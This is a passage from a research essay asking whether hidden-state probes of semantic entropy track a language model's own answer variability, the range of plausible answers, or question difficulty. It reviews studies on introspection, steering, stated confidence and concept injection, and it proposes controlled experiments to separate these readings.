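Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions, which human annotators checked. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and a third lacks the details needed to answer it. To make a question of the second kind, they rewrote one about both main factions in the English Civil War as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."

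They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, using the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer, 0.429 on questions with several, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and underspecified questions, where the right response to an underspecified question was to ask for clarification. All 16 measures did worse in the last two settings than on single-answer questions alone. A method that asks the model to state its confidence dropped the most, from 0.611 to 0.262 on questions with several right answers.

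Semantic entropy does worse on questions with several right answers because a model may give a different right answer on each run. *MAQA* (2024), the source of the original questions, found that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the top answer falls, while the combined probability of the valid answers stays about the same. Variability on these questions therefore need not mean ignorance. But the questions can't show whether a probe tracks the model's own variability (the self-directed reading) or the number of reasonable answers (the world-directed reading), because the two rise together.

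The questions from Goloburda and colleagues, who did not include hidden-state probes, would be a good test of whether a probe relies on features of the question such as obscure names. The English Civil War is well known, so a probe that treats familiar subjects as a sign of consistent answers would give the question about its factions a low score. A probe that follows either the model's variability or the spread of plausible answers would give it a high score, provided that the model names both factions across runs.

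Researchers could separate the other two readings by sorting the questions according to how much the model's sampled answers vary. Some models will probably name the Royalists nearly every time, even though they can name the Parliamentarians when asked for both sides. On such questions, variability is low even though two answers are correct.

Ambiguous questions may provide more such cases. *MAQA* also compared its questions with the ambiguous ones in AmbigQA, and found that uncertainty measures lost less accuracy on AmbigQA. *MAQA* attributes this to most ambiguous questions still calling for a single answer. A model may also settle on one interpretation and answer only that. Variability also fails to show ambiguity when different interpretations lead to the same answer, which *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) calls suppression. The opposite error, inflation, occurs when two wordings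 with the same meaning lead the model to different answers. Because of both errors, sampled answers cannot be used to label how many interpretations a question has.

### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched its meaning. On SciQ, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

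Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that have the same meaning in every sample. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC for telling these errors from correct answers was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. If the same samples are used to identify the repeated errors and to compute entropy, every such error has zero entropy and can at best tie with a correct answer, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The two values slightly above 0.5 presumably come from using separate samples for the two steps.

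When a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a question with one right answer, its variability and the number of reasonable answers are both low. These errors therefore cannot show whether a probe tracks the model's variability (the self-directed reading) or the number of reasonable answers (the world-directed reading). They can help show whether it tracks difficulty instead. If a semantic entropy probe gives these errors high scores, it is probably detecting that the question is hard.

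Researchers would have to match the temperatures before drawing that conclusion. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the less likely one 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. All 15 samples will then agree about 86% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same model gives the less likely answer 9% of the time, and about 61% of ten-answer samples will contain it. A probe trained on labels from a temperature of 1 could reasonably give some self-consistent errors a higher score.

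Tan and colleagues also trained small neural networks on hidden states to detect wrong answers. On self-consistent errors, these accuracy probes reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same question set. Semantic entropy doesn't help detect these errors, so the probes must be using something other than variability. Much of that information is also available to other models. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on Qwen's own hidden states scored 0.825. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models that read the same question and answer scored 0.813, and one on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874.

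Self-consistent errors, where a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, are mostly specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Another model often answers such questions correctly or in varied ways, so they are useful for comparing models.

Questions that nobody can answer are a better test of whether a probe predicts the model's variability or the spread of plausible answers. If a question asks about a future event, many answers are reasonable, but a model may invent the same one on every run. Its variability is then low while the spread of plausible answers is high.

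*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts responses into four groups by whether repeated samples agree and whether the model gives its own tokens high probability: Drift (confident but varying), Entrenched (confident and repeated), Confabulation (unconfident and varying) and Knotted (unconfident but repeated). On 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, between 88% and 93% of the responses from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were confident inventions. The Entrenched group contained 62.0% of the cases for Llama, 71.8% for GPT-4o and 71.2% for Gemini.

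Only the Llama figure is evidence of repetition. For GPT-4o and Gemini, agreement was measured by whether samples matched word for word, and it was zero for every question. The threshold could not divide the questions, so all of them fell into the two "repeated" groups by default. Even for Llama, 35% of the cases were in the groups with varying answers, and the threshold depended on the data. Unanswerable questions therefore seem to produce a mixture of repeated and varied invented answers. This is useful for a test because researchers can compare the two kinds while the spread of plausible answers stays high.

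*DECK* also includes questions about 115 obscure subjects. Confabulation was the largest group for all three models, as one would expect from guessing, but about 30% of the cases for GPT-4o and Gemini were Entrenched. Chauhan suggests that a fixed question such as "What is X's occupation?" leads a model to settle on a common answer, such as "politician", and repeat it. As with the mayor question, the model's memory leaves many answers open, but here it makes the same guess every time. Such questions could separate the self-directed reading from the world-directed reading, even when the latter counts only the model's own evidence.

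Chauhan trained a linear probe on Llama-3-8B to predict correctness on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.72. On the unanswerable questions, it fell to 0.44 at the last layer, or 0.43 without the compression used in the first run. Layer 8 reached 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.72. Because the labels marked correctness, these results do not favour either reading. A semantic entropy probe on the same questions would be more informative. If it gave low scores where Llama repeats the same invented answer and high scores where its invented answers vary, it would be tracking the model's variability. High scores in both cases would mean it was tracking either the spread of plausible answers or the difficulty of the question.

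### Comparing a model with a near-twin

Another approach is to test whether a model's hidden states predict its variability better than a similar model's hidden states do. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states, meaning a way of knowing about them that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that without such access, a language model's report about itself may be an inference from evidence that anyone could use. Similarly, if another model's states predict the first model's variability equally well, the probe need not be using anything specific to the first model.

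Both Zur and colleagues and He and Jiralerspong found that a model's own states had only a small advantage over a second model's, but such results depend on which second model is used. Comparison with a much weaker model can exaggerate the advantage, and comparison with a much stronger one can hide it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured the similarity between 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of the models differed only in the random seed at the start of training, and others were pretrained and post-trained versions of the same model.

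They measured each model's preference between two sentences, s₁ and s₂, directly from its probabilities:

D = ln P(s₁) − ln P(s₂)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If models can access their own probabilities, a model's replies should agree more closely with its own D than with the D of a very similar model.

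Song, Mahowald and Hu found that a model's replies matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of a model that differed only in its random seed, or of its pretrained or post-trained counterpart. On 294 pairs of sentences on which the models did not all agree, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies predicted the other's probabilities. After the researchers controlled for similarity, the within-model correlations were, if anything, slightly lower than expected. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result, even on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no right answer to make the models agree.

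The design is careful, and tests of variability should copy its use of near-twins. Its result covers only what models reply when asked, so their hidden states may still contain information that the replies don't reflect.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict them. They trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, against 31.8% for GPT-4o trained to predict Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, against 36.6% for Llama trained to predict GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap.

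One of their experiments is closely related to variability. They sampled 20 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 and compared the resulting distribution with the model's predictions about itself. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated prediction of the second character would be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. For Llama on one task, the mean absolute deviation from perfect calibration fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 afterwards, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour. The training used only the most likely answer to each prompt, so it contained no direct information about the spread of answers.

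Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own answer and then works out the property it was asked about. If so, its predictions would be well calibrated even without a state that represents how wide or narrow its output distribution is. The model would compute scores for "cat", "bear" and "bat" as usual, and later layers would replace each name with its second letter. Each letter would get the combined probability of the names it came from.

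They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. It then predicted its changed behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. This is relevant to the post-training case because the model's predictions about itself changed along with its behaviour, but those predictions were about which answers it gives, not how widely they vary.

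Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared on some tasks. They could not predict properties of long replies, such as the main character in a story, and GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer under questioning slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%). Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that the experiment did not control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and comparing very similar models would show how much of the gap remains.

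In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of each question's last token to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly, using either the model's own states or another model's. On full test sets, a model's own states had little or no advantage. One reason is that any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a probe that predicted one model's correctness would also predict the other's fairly well.

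They then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own states now did better than other models' states in all nine combinations of model and question set, but the advantage was small. In a later version that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth. On maths problems, a model's own states had no advantage, and on one of the two sets the other models' states usually did better.

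This way of selecting questions favours a model's own states. If a probe on Gemma's states has partly learned to detect Gemma's success, that signal gives the wrong prediction about Llama on every question where the two models differ. Part of the advantage on factual questions may therefore come from a penalty on probes that use the other model's states, although the same penalty should apply to maths, where no advantage appeared. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage comes from each model's recall of particular facts, which is specific to the model but is not a measure of its variability.

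The same procedure would work with variability as the target, using questions that one model answers consistently and its near-twin does not. If the model's own states predicted its variability no better than the near-twin's states did, that would be evidence against the self-directed reading. If they predicted it better, that would be evidence that the probe reads more than the question or the spread of plausible answers. It would not establish self-directed content, because states can predict variability without representing it, just as the weight in a loaded die affects the rolls without representing them.

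### Predictions for each case

The table gives the score that a semantic entropy probe should assign if it follows the model's variability at the reference temperature, if it follows the spread of plausible answers, and if it follows the difficulty of the question. Difficulty represents the many question features that a probe might use.

| Case | Follows variability | Follows plausible answers | Follows difficulty |
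|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "Name a fruit", after post-training makes "apple" almost certain | Low | High | Low |
| Random number from 1 to 10, but the model always says 7 | Low | High | Low |
| Familiar subject, several right answers, model varies | High | High | Low |
| Familiar subject, several right answers, model always gives the same one | Low | High | Low |
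| Hard question, one right answer, model always gives the same wrong one | Low | Low | High |
| Unanswerable question with many open outcomes, model always invents the same one | Low | High | High |
| Obscure fact, model guesses differently each time | High | Low on all the evidence, high on the model's memory | High |

A probe could be tracking variability, the spread of plausible answers, or difficulty. Two cases together can distinguish these possibilities, but no single case can, because the predicted scores are only high or low. On familiar questions with several right answers, where the model always gives the same one, the probe should score high only if it tracks the spread of plausible answers. On hard questions where the model repeats one wrong answer, it should score high only if it tracks difficulty. A probe that tracks variability should score low on both. A probe that fails on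 unusual questions might also score low on both, so the test needs familiar questions with varied answers as a check.

### A proposed experiment

Groups made by sorting existing questions may differ in some way nobody noticed. The experiment proposed below would avoid this by changing a model's variability at random while keeping the question and its right answers the same.

The researchers would start with an open model and the questions from *Why Don't You Know?* with several accepted answers, keeping those for which the model can give at least two. They would make two copies of the model and, for each question, toss a coin to decide which copy to train on one fixed right answer and which to train on a mix of right answers. On the English Civil War question, one copy might train on 40 examples of "Royalists" and the other on 20 of "Royalists" and 20 of "Parliamentarians". Minimizing the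 training loss should bring the first copy's entropy close to zero and the second's close to 0.69 nats. Both copies would see the question equally often and train only on right answers, so it should be equally familiar to both. The researchers would check the result with 100 samples per question at a temperature of 1, since ten samples give too coarse an estimate.

They would then train a semantic entropy probe on each copy, using ordinary factual questions not used in the fine-tuning, and score the test questions at the last prompt token. After subtracting each copy's average score, they would compute the share of questions on which the copy with varied answers scored higher. If the probes track the model's own variability, this share should be well above one half. If they track the spread of plausible answers or any feature of the question, it should be about one half, because both are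 identical for the two copies. With 400 questions, the standard error under chance is 0.025, so a share of 0.6 would be four standard errors above one half.

A second part would change the number of reasonable answers while keeping the model's variability near zero. Each prompt would contain a short passage naming four people in a town, then ask for the name of someone who was mayor in 1911. In one version, all four served as mayor that year. In the other, the first person served all year and the other three lost the election. The researchers would train the model to answer with the first name in the passage, which is right in both versions. A probe that follows the spread of plausible answers should score the version with four mayors higher, while one that follows variability should score the two about equally. Because the wording also differs slightly between versions, the test would need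 many phrasings of the passages and a control that changes the wording but not the number of mayors.

| Result | Scores follow the trained variability | Scores follow the number of mayors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the model's own variability | Yes | No |
| Probe reads the spread of plausible answers | No | Yes |
| Probe reads other features of the question | No | No |
| Probe mixes variability and plausible answers | Yes | Yes |

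The researchers should rely mainly on results from the middle layers, because the last layer's state at the end of the prompt directly produces the first token's probabilities. That state has to differ between the copies whenever their answers start differently. A difference that also appears in earlier layers, and in a direction learned from ordinary questions, would be harder to explain as a by-product of the final step. Even then, the experiment would not show whether the rest of the model uses the state as information about its variability.

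## Whether the model itself uses or can report its variability

Researchers fit semantic entropy probes from outside the model. If nothing inside the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers can act on that information but the model can't. Most higher-order theories would not count this as self-monitoring, and even Carruthers's dispositional account requires a system inside the model that could pick up the information.

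A model might use its variability, for instance by hedging on questions where its answers vary, or report it when asked. It could do either without the other, since it might hedge on those questions without being able to report why, or describe its variability correctly by inferring it from the question. Researchers test whether a model uses its variability by changing its hidden states and seeing how its behavior changes. They test whether it can report its variability mostly by asking it.

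### Changing a state to see what depends on it

Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden state during a run:

h′ = h + αu

Here u is a vector of length 1, such as the direction a probe reads, and α sets the strength of the push along it, with negative values pushing the opposite way. Ablation removes the component along u, as in amnesic probing. Hidden states differ in size from layer to layer, so *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) expresses the strength as a percentage of a reference length for each layer, from 0.1% to 200%. At 200%, the added vector is twice as long as a typical state and probably obscures most of what the state encodes, so effects at low strengths are more informative.

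Suppose researchers steer towards "high entropy" on a question that a model answers the same way every time.

| Effect of the steering | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The answers vary more, but the model hedges no more than before | The direction influences the answers, with no sign that anything monitors them |
| The answers stay the same, but the model hedges or declines more often | Later layers treat the state as a sign that the answer is unreliable |
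| The answers vary more and the model hedges more | Unclear, because the hedging could come from the steered state or from the changed answer scores |
| A random direction of the same size has the same effect | The push disrupted the state in general |

Hedging with unchanged answers would best support the self-directed reading, but a state that represented question difficulty could also produce it. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the model whether its answer is correct and whether it would give the same answer again. If its answers vary on "Name a fruit", it should say that its answer is correct but that it might name another fruit next time. On the mayor's first name, it should express doubt about both. If the model uses the state as information about its variability, changing the state should therefore change its replies about repeating an answer on both questions, but not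 its reply about correctness on the fruit question.

Steering shows that a state can affect behaviour, but probe results are needed to show that the state normally rises when the model's answers vary. Showing that a model uses a state that tracks its variability therefore requires both results for the same direction. Zur and colleagues steered a model towards one particular answer, which provides little evidence about any state that tracks how varied the answers are.

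### Experiments on entropy, confidence and doubt

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that steers or removes the direction a semantic entropy probe uses. The closest work concerns next-token entropy. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) sorted hidden states from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-70B by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction and averaged the states in each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so entropy was easy to decode. But when they pushed the post-trained model's states towards different points on the curve, its output entropy barely changed.

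The entropy representation may therefore be a by-product that has no effect on the model's behavior. It could also track entropy without controlling it, yet still influence how the model responds to uncertainty, for example by hedging. An experiment that measures only output entropy can't detect that influence.

A related quantity did have a causal effect. The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it just before it appeared. On average, a token sampled from the model's own predictions has a surprise equal to the entropy H of those predictions. G. and Lindsey found that entropy changes from one token to the next by roughly

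ΔH / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

where S is the token's surprise and a and β are fitted constants. If the entropy was 1 nat and the next token had a probability of 0.05, its surprise is 3.0 nats, so (S − H) / H is 2 and the model's next prediction should be more spread out. The constant β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering towards the states for high surprise raised output entropy, and steering towards those for low surprise lowered it.

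This is the clearest case of a model using a quantity defined by its own earlier predictions. It doesn't settle the dispute, because any sensible reader would also expect a wider range of continuations after an unexpected word. The steering was also coarse, covering 40 layers at once and ten contexts per condition.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that models act on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions, then asked them again with a fifth option, to abstain. The probability that a model gave its chosen option in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations, such as the question's topic and type. For a one-token answer, that probability is also the share of runs at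 a temperature of 1 that would choose the same option, apart from a calibration step. So a model that abstains when the probability is low abstains roughly when its answers would vary.

This pattern doesn't require a model to monitor anything. Suppose the abstention option always has a score of 2 and three of the four answers have a score of 0. The remaining answer might score 3 on a question the model can answer, beating abstention, and 1 on a question it can't, losing to abstention. The model's first-round confidence would have been 0.87 on the first question and 0.48 on the second. Confidence would predict abstention perfectly, although the model only compared the scores of five options.

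Kumaran and colleagues also had the models rate their own confidence in words in a separate run. These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, but they still predicted abstention when the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Abstention therefore seems to depend on something beyond the option scores of the first round.

One study tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions, using the difference between its average hidden states on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence prompts. Steering towards confidence reduced abstention, and steering away from it increased abstention. But the prompts had been sorted by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. The abstention option's average probability was 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group, so the direction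 partly encodes the model's tendency to abstain. Adding it would probably change abstention whether or not it also encodes confidence. A further analysis found that steering worked mainly by moving probability from the abstention option to the answers, which under greedy decoding is close to simply abstaining less often.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, derived their directions from words instead of labelled questions. They took terms that express doubt or certainty, calculated which changes in an intermediate layer would promote each term, and subtracted the average for certainty from the average for doubt. Steering along these directions can make a model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. This is good evidence that the directions influence what a model writes, but weak evidence about monitoring, because directions chosen to promote words of doubt would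 be expected to produce hesitant text. Their uncertainty score multiplies a model's alignment with these directions by its average next-token entropy, on the grounds that the two carry different information. If that is right, the states that make a model sound doubtful do not simply record how spread out its predictions are.

Controls matter in steering experiments. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports steering attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, along directions that separate correct from incorrect reasoning. On 512 problems, steering the heads that best separated the two had no consistent advantage over steering randomly chosen heads, and reversing the direction made no consistent difference. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* tests whether steering along an ambiguity direction affects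 ambiguous inputs more than clear versions of the same inputs. A study of variability could run the same kind of test with pairs of similar questions, one with varied answers and one with uniform answers.

### A preregistered study of stated confidence

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested how well a small model, Gemma 3 4B, can state its confidence and whether training can improve this. Cacioli filed the training procedure and a stopping rule before collecting any evaluation data. The model answered 57.2% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly but gave a near-maximal confidence rating 97.7% of the time. The table shows how well different signals ranked its right answers above its wrong ones.

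| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.701 |
| Linear probe, weakest of six positions (first layer) | 0.619 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.805 |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 0.837 |

The hidden states therefore contained much more information about correctness than the model's stated confidence did.

For the training, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions at a temperature of 0.7 and counted how many were correct. The count set a target confidence, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. Fine-tuning taught the model to give its most common answer followed by the target confidence. To avoid teaching wrong answers, the preregistered procedure kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was correct. On 963 of these (87%), all ten answers were correct, so the target was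 95%.

Because the targets were so similar, the model could fit the training data well by writing 95% every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell to 49.6%, and the share of near-maximal ratings rose to 98.4%. Under the preregistered rule, this result meant stopping.

Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the preregistered plan. This raised the AUROC to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501. The gain was 0.168 in a paired comparison (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), smaller than the 0.220 difference between the two headline scores. The retrained model almost always gave a rating of 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively, so it had learned a yes/no judgment instead of a graded one. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well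 as the ratings, and some of the gain may come from answers that are easier to judge. Cacioli describes the result as exploratory, and it comes from one model and one training run. Even after training, the stated confidence did worse than a probe on the untrained model.

This study is also limited as evidence about variability because its target, which Cacioli calls self-consistency, counts the answers that match an answer key. Like P(IK), the target therefore ignores how much the wrong answers vary. On 729 of the 2,000 questions, none of the ten answers was correct, and the target was 5% whether the model had repeated one wrong answer or given ten different ones.

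The same point affects the comparison with sampling. Cacioli reports that the ten-answer count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.999 and that the trained model recovered about 77.5% of this signal. The 0.999 is unsurprising, because the count shows whether the model usually gets that question right. The 77.5% is the trained model's AUROC divided by the count's, which overstates the recovery because guessing already scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the trained model recovered about 55%.

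The failed version suggests that a model trained to state how much its answers vary would need many training questions with varied answers, or it would learn to give the same estimate every time. As with P(IK), the training might create the ability instead of revealing one the model already had.

### Describing the answer distribution without sampling

A stated percentage is a very crude summary of an answer distribution. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (*Self-reflective Uncertainties*, 2025) asked whether models can describe the whole distribution in words. If a model's answers to "What is the main city of France?" are mostly Paris but sometimes Toulouse or Marseille, a good description would name all three and identify Paris as the most likely.

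A description is scored by hiding one word of a fresh answer sampled from the model. Another model guesses the missing word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The closer the two sets of guesses are, the higher the description scores. In a check with 1,000 questions, a complete description scored higher than one that left out some possibilities 94.2% of the time.

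The study compared four kinds of output on three sets of factual questions: a greedy answer, a summary of all possible answers that the model gave when asked directly, the same summary with step-by-step reasoning, and a summary the model wrote after reading 20 of its own samples. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
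|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Across sixteen models, summaries of the answer distribution written without sampling did not consistently beat the ordinary answer, and with larger models they were usually worse. Four models trained to reason did no better. Summaries of 20 samples beat the ordinary answer for all but the smallest model. Models can therefore describe their answer distributions well when given samples, but this requires no access to hidden states, and any other reader of the samples could do it.

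The ordinary answer is a strong baseline because it is the ideal description whenever the model always gives the same answer. To beat it, a model has to detect when its answers vary. Qwen2.5 72B gave varied answers on 46% of questions and uniform answers on the other 54%. On two-thirds of the questions with uniform answers, or 36% of all questions, its summary after step-by-step reasoning still listed several answers. The prompt may explain some of this, since asking for all possible answers invites a list. Still, if the model's replies could use the information that a semantic entropy probe reads, one would expect the model to distinguish the two kinds of question better than this.

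Results are more positive for predictions about choices between two options. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines introspection in terms of a model's policy π, the probabilities it gives to its possible outputs after a prompt s. A model is f-introspective if it can accurately compute some property f(π, s) directly, without reasoning steps in which it could simulate its own answer. If f is semantic entropy, an f-introspective model can accurately compute its own variability.

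They didn't test that property, but one of their tasks comes close. Models faced ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, and ten runs with reasoning gave the probability of each action. Without reasoning, the models then predicted their eventual choice and, for comparison, answered the dilemma immediately. For GPT 5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, than the immediate answers were.

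A model could get this result without any information about itself, just by making less extreme predictions. Suppose it chooses action A in 70% of reasoned runs. If its immediate answers give A a probability of 0.99, the divergence is 0.78 nats. Forecasting 50% for every dilemma would cut this to 0.08, so that constant forecast would be a useful baseline.

Naphade and colleagues also found that, across their tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). But the models differed in many ways, and Song, Mahowald and Hu's work on very similar models suggests that such models might have done about as well.

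### What a report of variability would have to show

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This influence must not run through text the model has already written. The description must also draw on a representation of the state, and not just put the state into words.

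These criteria are hard to meet for variability. A model that reads ten of its own answers and reports that they differ is relying on text it has written. A model that replies "Paris, or perhaps Toulouse" because both names have high scores is only putting its output distribution into words.

Lindsey added vectors representing concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The vector for "all caps", for example, is the difference between a model's activations on text in capital letters and on ordinary text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says the experiments don't directly demonstrate a representation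 of the model's internal state.

Nobody seems to have tried the same with variability, where false reports would be especially informative. Researchers could inject a "my answers vary" direction while asking a model a question that it always answers the same way. If the model kept giving the same answer but reported that its answers would vary, the report would be false yet caused by an internal state, which would partly meet the error condition.

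Singh and colleagues object that concept injection puts a model in an unusual state, so a correct report may show only that the model detects something odd. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original design, but they often mistook these prompts for injections. Even when they could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no intervention, they failed to tell the two interventions apart. Lindsey tested Claude models, which might do better.

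The equivalent control for variability would be to take a question the model always answers the same way and claim in the prompt that people disagree about it. If the model then reported that its answers vary, it would be responding to the prompt's description of the question.

Self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues suggested as the explanation for their results, is a harder problem. Singh and colleagues accept that it gives a model access that an outside observer lacks, but they deny that the model thereby represents its own processing, since it reads the property off an ordinary answer. This argument is harder to apply to variability, because a single answer has none. To report variability, the model would have to compare its scores for several candidate answers, which looks more like monitoring than reading the second letter of a word does. Whether the comparison counts as a representation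 of those scores still depends on how later processing uses the result.

Accurate reports also may not depend on the entropy that researchers can decode. In another experiment by G. and Lindsey, Llama-3.1-70B answered a question and then judged whether someone else had written the first words of its answer. The judgment depended on the topic the model had intended to write about. When the researchers replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a related prompt, they could make it reject its own words or accept words it hadn't written. The part of this change that lay along the entropy and surprise representations had no effect on the judgment, and the rest reproduced the full effect. The report was about authorship, but it shows that a model can have decodable entropy and a working self-report that doesn't use it.

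A model could also answer "Would your answers vary?" by considering the question rather than its own variability. Some philosophers hold that people often learn what they believe in a similar way, by considering whether a claim is true. This method would work for most factual questions but fail where post-training has narrowed the model's answers. G. and Lindsey's prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", could be used to test for this. On all eight prompts, with 50 samples each, the post-trained Llama favoured a single topic more heavily than the pretrained version did. A model that judged by the question would predict a wide range of foods, while a model that could report its own variability would predict that it will usually name the same one.
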